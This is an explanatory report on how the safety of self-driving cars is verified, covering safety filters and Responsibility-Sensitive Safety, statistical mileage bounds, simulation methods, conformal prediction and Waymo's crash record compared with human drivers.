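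With a worst-case shield, a system that starts in a safe state always has another safe action, as long as the model is right. If the model is wrong, the system can run out of safe actions. With a probabilistic shield, this can also happen by chance, even if the model is right. The system then needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available, and the original guarantee no longer applies.

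Könighofer and colleagues also simulated a drone delivering packages in wind that had a 5 percent chance of displacing it. With a threshold of zero, which allowed no risk, the drone took a long detour around the buildings. With thresholds of 3 and 5 percent over 20 steps, it flew between the buildings, staying slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these thresholds than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

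Current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states, but a model of traffic can easily have more. Five cars, each with 100 possible positions and 20 possible speeds, have 2,000⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶, possible joint states. A practical filter for road traffic therefore has to work out what could happen from the current situation instead of computing an answer for every situation in advance.

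### A fail-safe manoeuvre at every step

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed filters of this kind that use reachability analysis while the car drives. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* describes a version for motorways that runs every 0.4 seconds.

1. It calculates every position that each other vehicle could reach in the next two seconds within physical limits and traffic rules.
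2. It calculates which states its own car could reach without entering those positions.
3. It keeps only paths that end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. On a motorway, this means a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, even if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop.
4. From these, it selects the path closest to the one the policy proposed.

If no new path qualifies, the car continues along the last approved path, which ends in a safe state. The car therefore always has a fail-safe manoeuvre ready, provided other drivers behave as assumed. If they don't, and the approved path runs out, an emergency planner makes the car brake or accelerate as hard as possible.

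Wang and Althoff tested the filter on 2,816 40-second scenarios taken from drone recordings of German motorways. In each scenario, they replaced one recorded car with the simulated car. They first tested the filter with random actions instead of the policy's, which is a severe test. The simulated car never caused a collision or left the road. But 18 percent of runs stopped at the start because the filter found no safe path, and 12 percent ended in collisions that Wang and Althoff attribute to other vehicles. Some of these collisions may have happened because the other cars followed their recorded paths and couldn't react.

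They then removed the scenarios that began with no safe path along the road and trained a policy with the filter in place. The car caused no collisions throughout training, and the policy learned much faster than one trained without the filter. The unfiltered policy crashed or left the road almost every time in the first third of its training.

The filter's calculations took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between updates. Wang and Althoff expect that removing the program's slower Python parts would speed it up. In their comparison, an earlier filter based on control barrier functions caused more accidents as the planning period grew, partly because it assumed that cars ahead would brake in their lanes and did not allow for lane changes. This is a weakness of that filter's traffic model and doesn't show that barrier functions in general are worse.

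*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) puts a similar filter around a language model. The model, GPT-4o, receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, such as "decelerate, follow lane". The filter uses the highest-ranked manoeuvre that it finds safe, or a fail-safe manoeuvre if it finds none. The table shows results from a simulated four-lane motorway with dense traffic. Each row covers 30 runs of six seconds, and the distances include only runs without a collision. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without a formal check.

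| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 95 m | none |
| Filter checks the most likely path of other cars | 73% | 94 m | 7% |
| Same, and enforces traffic rules | 97% | 68 m | 25% |
| Filter checks every legal movement of other cars | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| Same, and enforces traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |

When the filter accounted for only the most likely behaviour of other cars, about a quarter of runs still had a collision. Accounting for every legal movement prevented all collisions and only slightly reduced the distance travelled. Enforcing the traffic rules as well made the car much slower, partly because many runs began with the cars too close together and the controlled car had to brake hard to restore the gap. The language model took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, while the safety check took 0.03 seconds.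 A real car would therefore have to rely on the fail-safe manoeuvre while waiting for the model, or use a smaller one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to define safe driving mathematically comes from the driving technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the observation that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can do nothing if they all close in. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes an accident. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

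- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The formula for the first rule extends the earlier calculation of a safe gap behind a hard-braking leader, by allowing for a rear car that is still accelerating when the front car brakes. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's response time and a its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or more, and the front car at b_f or less. The safe distance is

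d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is at most 2 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at up to 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and reaches 21 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 or more, the safe distance is

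10.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 40.4 metres.

If it brakes at 6 or more, the distance is only 22.0 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_r or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_f and doesn't reverse. If the front car can brake harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so the formula only needs to cover those two moments.

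That reasoning fails if the rear car can brake harder than the front one. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* notes that RSS does not cover this case. For example, suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with no response time. The rear car needs 25 metres to stop and the front car 28, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is faster for the first 1.25 seconds and gains 3.1 metres in that time. If it starts 2 metres behind, it hits the front car while both are still moving.

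RSS fits into the Simplex architecture. Hasuo explains that the decision module can check the safe distance, and the baseline controller can do the required braking. A learned planner can drive the car the rest of the time.

### Wrong assumptions about brakes and sensors

The guarantee is sensitive to the assumed braking rates. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 22.0 metres because it expects to brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres an hour. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance grows by 5 metres.

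A designer could allow for the front car stopping instantly, for example in a collision. If the following car brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is then 65 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the assumed limits. A legal limit would define how hard a designer may assume the front car will brake, but a sports car could still brake harder.

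The formula also depends on correct measurements. In the 40.4-metre example, suppose the front car is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors report 20. The safe distance is then 45.1 metres, so the rear car may follow almost 5 metres too closely. Designers can add a margin for errors of this size, but no margin helps if the perception system misses a pedestrian. Könighofer and colleagues note that shields likewise cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

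Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose sensing every object with at least two independent subsystems. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but fog or an unusual object could cause cameras and lasers to fail together.

### Caution and blame

Filters can keep a car safe by slowing it down. In Krasowski's example, a vehicle must let a moving obstacle pass before it continues, and it reaches its goal later with a hard guarantee than with a probabilistic one. Such a delay may be acceptable, but braking for dangers that rarely occur can create risks for the cars behind. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with dense traffic, the filter that considered every legal movement obeyed the rule against unnecessary hard braking in only about half of the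 time steps, unless it also enforced the traffic rules. Hasuo suggests that filters could be less restrictive if they allowed swerving as well as braking, since a car with more ways to avoid a collision can safely follow more closely.

Neither RSS nor Althoff's filters count it as a failure when a driver behind follows too closely and hits the car. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that the filters leave out behaviour for which the other driver would be solely responsible. This is why Wang and Althoff could report that their car never caused a collision, even though 12 percent of the random-action runs ended in one.

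Some such limit is unavoidable, because a car that allowed for every illegal manoeuvre could hardly move. Hasuo also sees a practical benefit in having a clear rule for who is liable after a crash. But passengers and pedestrians care whether they get hurt, and a proof that the car was not to blame doesn't show how often that will happen. The fifth RSS rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to avoid other people's accidents when it safely can.

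### The dispute over provably safe cars

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, has argued that provably safe driving is feasible in a narrow sense. He argues that engineers can prove that a car will not cause a crash under stated assumptions, then use ordinary reliability engineering to show that the sensors and other parts meet those assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the stronger claim that there would be no accidents at all if every road user followed the researchers' rules.

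Critics reply that these proofs assume away most of the difficulty of driving. A proof about a model of traffic applies to real traffic only if the model includes everything that matters, and nobody can prove that it does. The learned controller is also unprotected in any scenario without an RSS rule. Hasuo, who favours RSS, acknowledges that each rule covers one type of scenario and that writing a full set would take an enormous effort.

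Manheim's claim is convincing for one car following another on a motorway, where the physics is simple and engineers can measure braking performance. For city streets, it describes a research programme more than an available guarantee. Even there, a filter with an incomplete list of rules can prevent some crashes, and developers can add rules without retraining the driving model.

Companies already use independent checks, although not necessarily with a proof. Waymo, for example, checks trajectories onboard with a layer it described in 2026 as AI-based. The Simplex argument works because the switch and the backup are simple enough to analyse. If Waymo's layer includes learned parts, a proof would have to cover those too.

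The mathematics and the code can also contain errors. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small mistake in the original derivation of the RSS distance. Computer-checked proofs reduce this risk. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars obeying the RSS following rules do not collide. The method also translates the verified model into Python code while preserving the proof.

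Proofs about code are becoming much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. Similar tools could probably prove that a filter's program calculates the 40.4 metres correctly from the assumed braking limits, but not that the car in front will brake no harder than 8 metres per second squared. Engineers have to check that assumption against real cars and roads.

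## Statistical bounds from simulation and test driving

Engineers can also drive a car and count its failures. This requires no model of the controller or of other traffic, so it works for a driving network of any size. But serious crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can drive many miles without one.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an unknown rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95 percent upper limit on r is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

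e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

After a million miles without a crash, for example, the upper limit is three crashes per million miles. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a crash. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the car's true rate is below the limit.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

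The required distance has hardly changed since. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. A later issue (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles if that rate held.

A car that is slightly safer than a human driver would probably fail this test. A car with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of completing the required 275 million miles without a death. At half the human rate the chance is 22 percent, and at a tenth it is 74 percent. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

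Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for stronger claims and more common events. The last row of the table is for a car that is 20 percent better than human drivers and a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
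| The car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 percent better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Companies can therefore gather good evidence about injuries long before they can say much about deaths. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026, which is enough for the injury comparison but well short of the 11 billion miles in the first column.

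### Software, conditions and independence

These distances apply only if the software stays the same. Miles driven before an update count only if engineers can show that the new version is no more dangerous. If a company updates its hundred cars every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. Even if a version causes no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate is about 150 times the human rate.

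Conditions also have to stay the same, because a clean record on dry city streets is weak evidence of safety in snow. The figure for human drivers combines very different kinds of travel, including motorcycling, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 23 per 100 million miles. A fair comparison would use human drivers in similar vehicles on the same roads.

The formula also assumes that miles are independent, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one unusual condition can affect many of them at once. Suppose a dangerous kind of fog occurs on one day in a hundred. A very large fleet could drive 275 million miles in 30 days and still have a 74 percent chance of never meeting that fog. Those miles would satisfy the formula, but for this danger the company would have only 30 independent observations.

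### Making crashes common in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can test one version of the software in any conditions they choose. But if the simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, nearly all the miles are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent, then weights the results to correct for the increase.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads, and the simulator makes it happen in one of every ten. Cut-ins are then 1,000 times as common as on real roads, so each crash caused by a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce five such crashes, the estimated rate is five per million encounters. At the real cut-in rate, engineers would need to simulate about a million encounters to see five crashes.

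Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the general formula. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of traffic x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the modified simulator. The estimated crash probability over n runs is

(1/n) × [ W(x₁)C(x₁) + … + W(xₙ)C(xₙ) ], with W(x) = P(x)/q(x),

where C(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

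The weight W is the product of one ratio for each action whose probability the simulator changed. If the simulator altered many cars at every step, the weights would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the average. Liu and colleagues therefore alter one vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible. To choose the vehicle, they score each action by multiplying its normal probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. For example, a hard cut-in with a probability of 0.001 and a crash chance of 0.2 scores 0.0002, while a slight drift with a probability of 0.01 and a crash chance of 0.001 scores 0.00001. They add up the scores for each vehicle, and the one with the highest total becomes the adversary. The simulator then makes that vehicle's dangerous actions more frequent.

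A 2023 study in *Nature* by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues made this approach prominent. They removed the uneventful stretches from the driving data and used the rest to train adversarial vehicles with reinforcement learning. A real car then drove on test tracks among these virtual vehicles. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the required test miles by 99.99 percent. That reduction would turn 275 million miles into 27,500.

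The reduction in testing is probably smaller for failures peculiar to machines. Liu and colleagues estimate crash chances using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. A situation that is harmless for a human but that the car's software mishandles would therefore get a low estimate, and the simulator would not make it more frequent.

### Checking the simulator against real roads

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test site (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The system crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, a fault its developers fixed.

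The method clearly showed that the driver was poor, but a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would have shown this too. Confirming that a car is as safe as a human driver is much harder, and depends more on how realistic the simulator is.

To check the simulation's realism, Liu and colleagues measured how often the simulated human drivers crashed. The rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types also resembled that in Ann Arbor.

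This agreement is partly a result of tuning. Simulated drivers crash because they sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crashes matched real statistics. A stronger check would compare the simulator with crashes not used in the tuning. Even that would not show how people react to a self-driving car, which may brake when a human driver would not.

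Other researchers focus on making individual crashes realistic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that importance sampling often relies on simplified traffic models. Its method searches directly for dangerous movements of the surrounding cars and penalizes those that stray too far from normal traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that looks up real crashes relevant to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

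Falsification is a deliberate search for failures. It can prove that a car is unsafe in some situation, and the failure it finds helps developers fix the car. But if the search finds no failures, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the search didn't sample situations at the rates they occur on the road.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

The longest distances between failures come from self-play, in which one policy controls every road user. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained such a policy at Apple over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). That is about 9,500 years of driving, simulated in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy, a network with six million parameters, learned on altered versions of eight maps without recordings of human drivers.

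The reward favours reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and staying aligned with the lane, and penalises running red lights or stop signs and harsh acceleration or jerk. The researchers gave each simulated road user random weights for these terms and supplied them to the policy as an input, so the same network learned to drive cautiously with some weights and to run red lights with others. The policy doesn't receive the other road users' weights, so it has to cope with neighbours whose intentions are hidden from it. After training, the designer picks the weights.

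For the final long-distance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose weights that prioritised safety for every road user. They also reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often. The policy then averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for US drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

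The result is strong evidence that self-play can produce a policy that almost never collides with careful copies of itself, but it isn't an estimate of the crash rate on real roads, where other drivers may be drunk or distracted. The simulator also gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to infer from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone transfers such policies to real vehicles.

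Their other tests suggest that the collision rate depends heavily on the surrounding traffic. In one benchmark, the policy drove among simulated cars that followed the paths of recorded human drivers, and it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed most of these to faulty starting positions or to the other simulated drivers, and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so those five amount to at least one collision per 880 kilometres. The scenes include many difficult interactions, so this isn't a road crash rate either, but it is far higher than one per 3 million kilometres.

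*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with different software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not match the performance Apple reported. The researchers made major changes to the training, so the shortfall doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the result is hard to repeat.

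### Conformal prediction

Statistical guarantees can also cover individual predictions. A planner relies on a network to predict where other cars will be in a few seconds, and these predictions may be wrong by an unknown amount. Conformal prediction uses the network's past errors to calculate a margin around each new prediction.

Suppose engineers have recordings of 99 encounters that they did not use to train the network. For each encounter, they measure the distance between the other car's predicted and actual positions after two seconds. The 95th smallest of these errors is, say, 3.2 metres. If a new encounter comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than 3.2 metres is at least 95 percent. The planner can keep its car out of a circle of that radius around the predicted position,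 enlarged to allow for the size of both vehicles.

In general, with K recorded encounters and a permitted miss probability of α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (K + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because a less accurate network produces a larger circle. But if the circle is too large, the planner may find no path around it.

A planned path needs a margin at many moments. If ten separate circles each have a 5 percent chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50 percent. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating the largest error over the whole path in each recording, instead of each circle separately.

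The 95 percent guarantee holds on average over all encounters. If a tenth of encounters are cut-ins, the margin could be large enough in every ordinary encounter but only half of the cut-ins, and the average would still be 95 percent. Very high coverage also requires a lot of data. For a miss probability of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 recorded encounters, so rare events are again a problem.

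The guarantee fails when the new encounter does not resemble the recorded ones. Snow or a new city can cause this, and so can the planner. Suppose the recordings come from a car that kept long gaps, and the new planner merges into shorter ones. Other drivers will brake and swerve more often than they did in the recordings, so the errors grow while the radius stays at 3.2 metres. The engineers can make new recordings and recalculate the radius, but the new radius changes how the planner drives, which changes the other drivers' reactions again.

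One remedy is to enlarge the circle after every miss and shrink it slowly after successes, which can keep the long-run share of misses near 5 percent even if conditions change. But the misses may cluster on the first snowy morning, when a correct margin matters most.

### Rules without a time limit

A conformal margin covers a few seconds, but the rule "never crash" has no time limit. Researchers often express such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An algorithm can then train a policy to maximise the probability that it obeys the rule.

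Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked whether such training can find, with high confidence, a policy whose chance of obeying the rule is within a chosen distance of the best possible. They allowed the number of trials to depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the size of the environment, but not on unknown probabilities within it. They proved that this is possible in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the policy has obeyed the rule.

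Suppose a car makes the same trip every day and can use either of two lanes. One lane is safe and the other causes a crash with probability p per trip, but the car's controller has no information about which is which. If the car always uses the dangerous lane, it will eventually crash, so choosing the wrong lane changes the long-run outcome from no crash to a certain one.

With p at one in a million, 10,000 practice trips will almost certainly include no crash, and the algorithm can then only guess. The bound that Yang, Littman and Carbin derive for the number of trials N is

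N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p),

where δ is the permitted chance of learning the wrong policy. For δ = 0.05, this gives about 2.3 million trips. If p is ten times smaller, the car needs ten times as many, and since nobody knows p, no number of trips is enough for every case.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule such as "do not crash in the next five seconds". A danger too rare to appear in many trials adds very little risk over five seconds, so missing it hardly affects the accuracy. Engineers can also obtain a guarantee for unlimited time if they know the smallest value p could have. The theorem applies only to learning from trials, not to model checking, which calculates the probabilities from a known model. For a car on public roads, however, nobody has a complete model or a reliable minimum for p.

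### The dispute over coverage

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, rejects simulated mileage as proof of safety. In an October 2026 interview, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he responded to American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. By the 3/n rule, 10 billion such miles would put the upper limit on the accident rate at 0.03 accidents of any kind per 100 million miles, far below the human rate for deaths alone. Sifakis considers such claims technically meaningless unless the company relates the simulated miles to real ones and describes the weather, roads and vehicles.

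Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody has established criteria for deciding whether tests of a self-driving car cover every kind of dangerous situation. He says such criteria are well developed for conventional software. By his count, driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each one separately, but then have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 3,375 possible sequences of three, even without variations in speed or traffic.

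Sifakis advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet to 100,000 cars by 2030 and is promoting a step-by-step method of this kind. He therefore has an interest in that alternative, though his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Liu and colleagues offer a partial answer for single manoeuvres. They assume that if a car passes one test, it will probably also pass sufficiently similar ones. Each passed test therefore covers a range of similar cases, and this range is narrower for harder tests. They describe each cut-in by the distance between the two cars and their relative speed, and use 11,701 recorded cut-ins to determine which combinations are realistic. They then cover the realistic combinations with 36 test cases, placed more densely where avoiding a crash requires harder braking.

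The weak point is the assumption that a controller that passes a test will also pass similar cases. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed test to 1, so part of the resulting confidence comes from the assumption rather than the tests. Neural networks can react very differently to nearly identical situations, as the aircraft networks did when an angle jumped from 180 to −180 degrees. The example also describes a cut-in with only two numbers, which leaves out much of a real one. Adding more numbers greatly increases the cases to test. A grid with ten values for each number has 100 cases for two numbers and 10 billion for ten.

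Defenders of scenario tests can reply that ordinary situations matter more than exotic ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their 14 scenarios represent crash types that make up 63 percent of reported crashes in the surrounding county. Autoware failed eight of them, so scenario tests can justify rejecting a car even when they don't cover every situation.

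*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring coverage more directly, by the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous for a car. This measure doesn't require knowing how often each scenario occurs. But a car that fails in a small set of everyday situations could score better than one that fails in a large set of situations that almost never arise.

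Sifakis's demand for coverage is too strict for test driving on real roads. Random sampling puts an upper bound on the total failure rate, including failures nobody has thought of, so the 3/n rule requires only enough miles in the conditions where the car will operate, not a list of dangers. His objection is much stronger for simulated miles, because a simulator can produce only the dangers that its designers or its data put there. If it doesn't include black ice, even ten billion miles without a failure provide no evidence about how the car handles it.

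## Crash records and investigated failures of deployed vehicles

Waymo has by far the largest public record of real driving with nobody at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

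The reduction is also 82 percent for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off (about 80 instead of 437). It is 95 percent for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (3 instead of 58). The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

### How Waymo built the human comparison

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's researchers then made three choices that affect the result.

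Human benchmarks for robotaxi fleets count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate is like each driver's, because its record usually includes only one of the cars involved. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the fleet's rate with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

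The injury-crash comparison also divides the police-reported figure by 0.68 to account for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32 percent of the total. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this correction.

The adjustment for location is probably the choice with the largest effect. Crashes are more common in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving, so the researchers give more weight to the human crash rate in those areas. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for over half of the crashes expected of human drivers but less than a third of the miles. In the other four areas combined, the reduction in injury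 crashes is about 73 percent.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and the regulator publishes the reports. Anyone can therefore check the crash counts, but the mileage figures come only from Waymo.

### Crash types and their uncertainty

Waymo's peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The company has since applied the same method to the longer record. The table shows the main types of injury crash. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published counts on the assumption that crashes are independent and the human rate is exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

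| Type of injury crash | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
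| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and a car has little control over whether someone hits it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. In an earlier review of 45 serious crashes, Understanding AI found that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault began when a wheel detached, a problem unrelated to the software.

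### A count by the insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, repeated the comparison by another method. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They removed trivial crashes from the self-driving total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. After they excluded incidents such as those on private property or under manual driving, 736 remained. They judged that only 159 of these would have led to a police call, even with every "maybe" counted as a yes.

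Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. The cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than humans did. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 percent less often, but the interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more, so the cars' braking may still surprise drivers behind them. The rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

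The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but differ widely on the human injury rate in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate. Correcting for unreported crashes raises it to 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because they used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted the districts its cars use. Waymo's approach seems fairer because it more closely matches where the cars drive. Even against 1.87, the Waymo cars' San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent lower, so the benefit is hard to dispute, though its size is open to argument.

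### Deaths

Waymo does not yet compare its deaths with those of human drivers, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the rate in the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, so even a count as low as two could be due to chance. Waymo's cars have already been present at fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another vehicle died.

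The company also has indirect evidence from simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator in the ways already discussed. The fall in serious-injury crashes is better evidence, since many of the same errors cause fatal crashes, but nobody has shown that deaths fall by the same proportion.

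### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, is a prominent critic of such comparisons. He objects that the software keeps changing, that people help the cars remotely, that many of the cars are empty, that the average human driver is a poor standard, and that results from one city may not hold in another.

The software objection is statistically correct. Waymo combines miles from every version, arguing that smaller samples would be inconclusive, so a serious fault in last week's version would hardly change the total. It relies on internal tests to approve each release. The record does allow a rough check for gradual decline. Up to June 2025, Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million. Subtracting these from the later totals leaves about 46 in the following 175 million miles, or 0.26 per million.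 On average, the newer versions were no worse, even though the company was expanding quickly.

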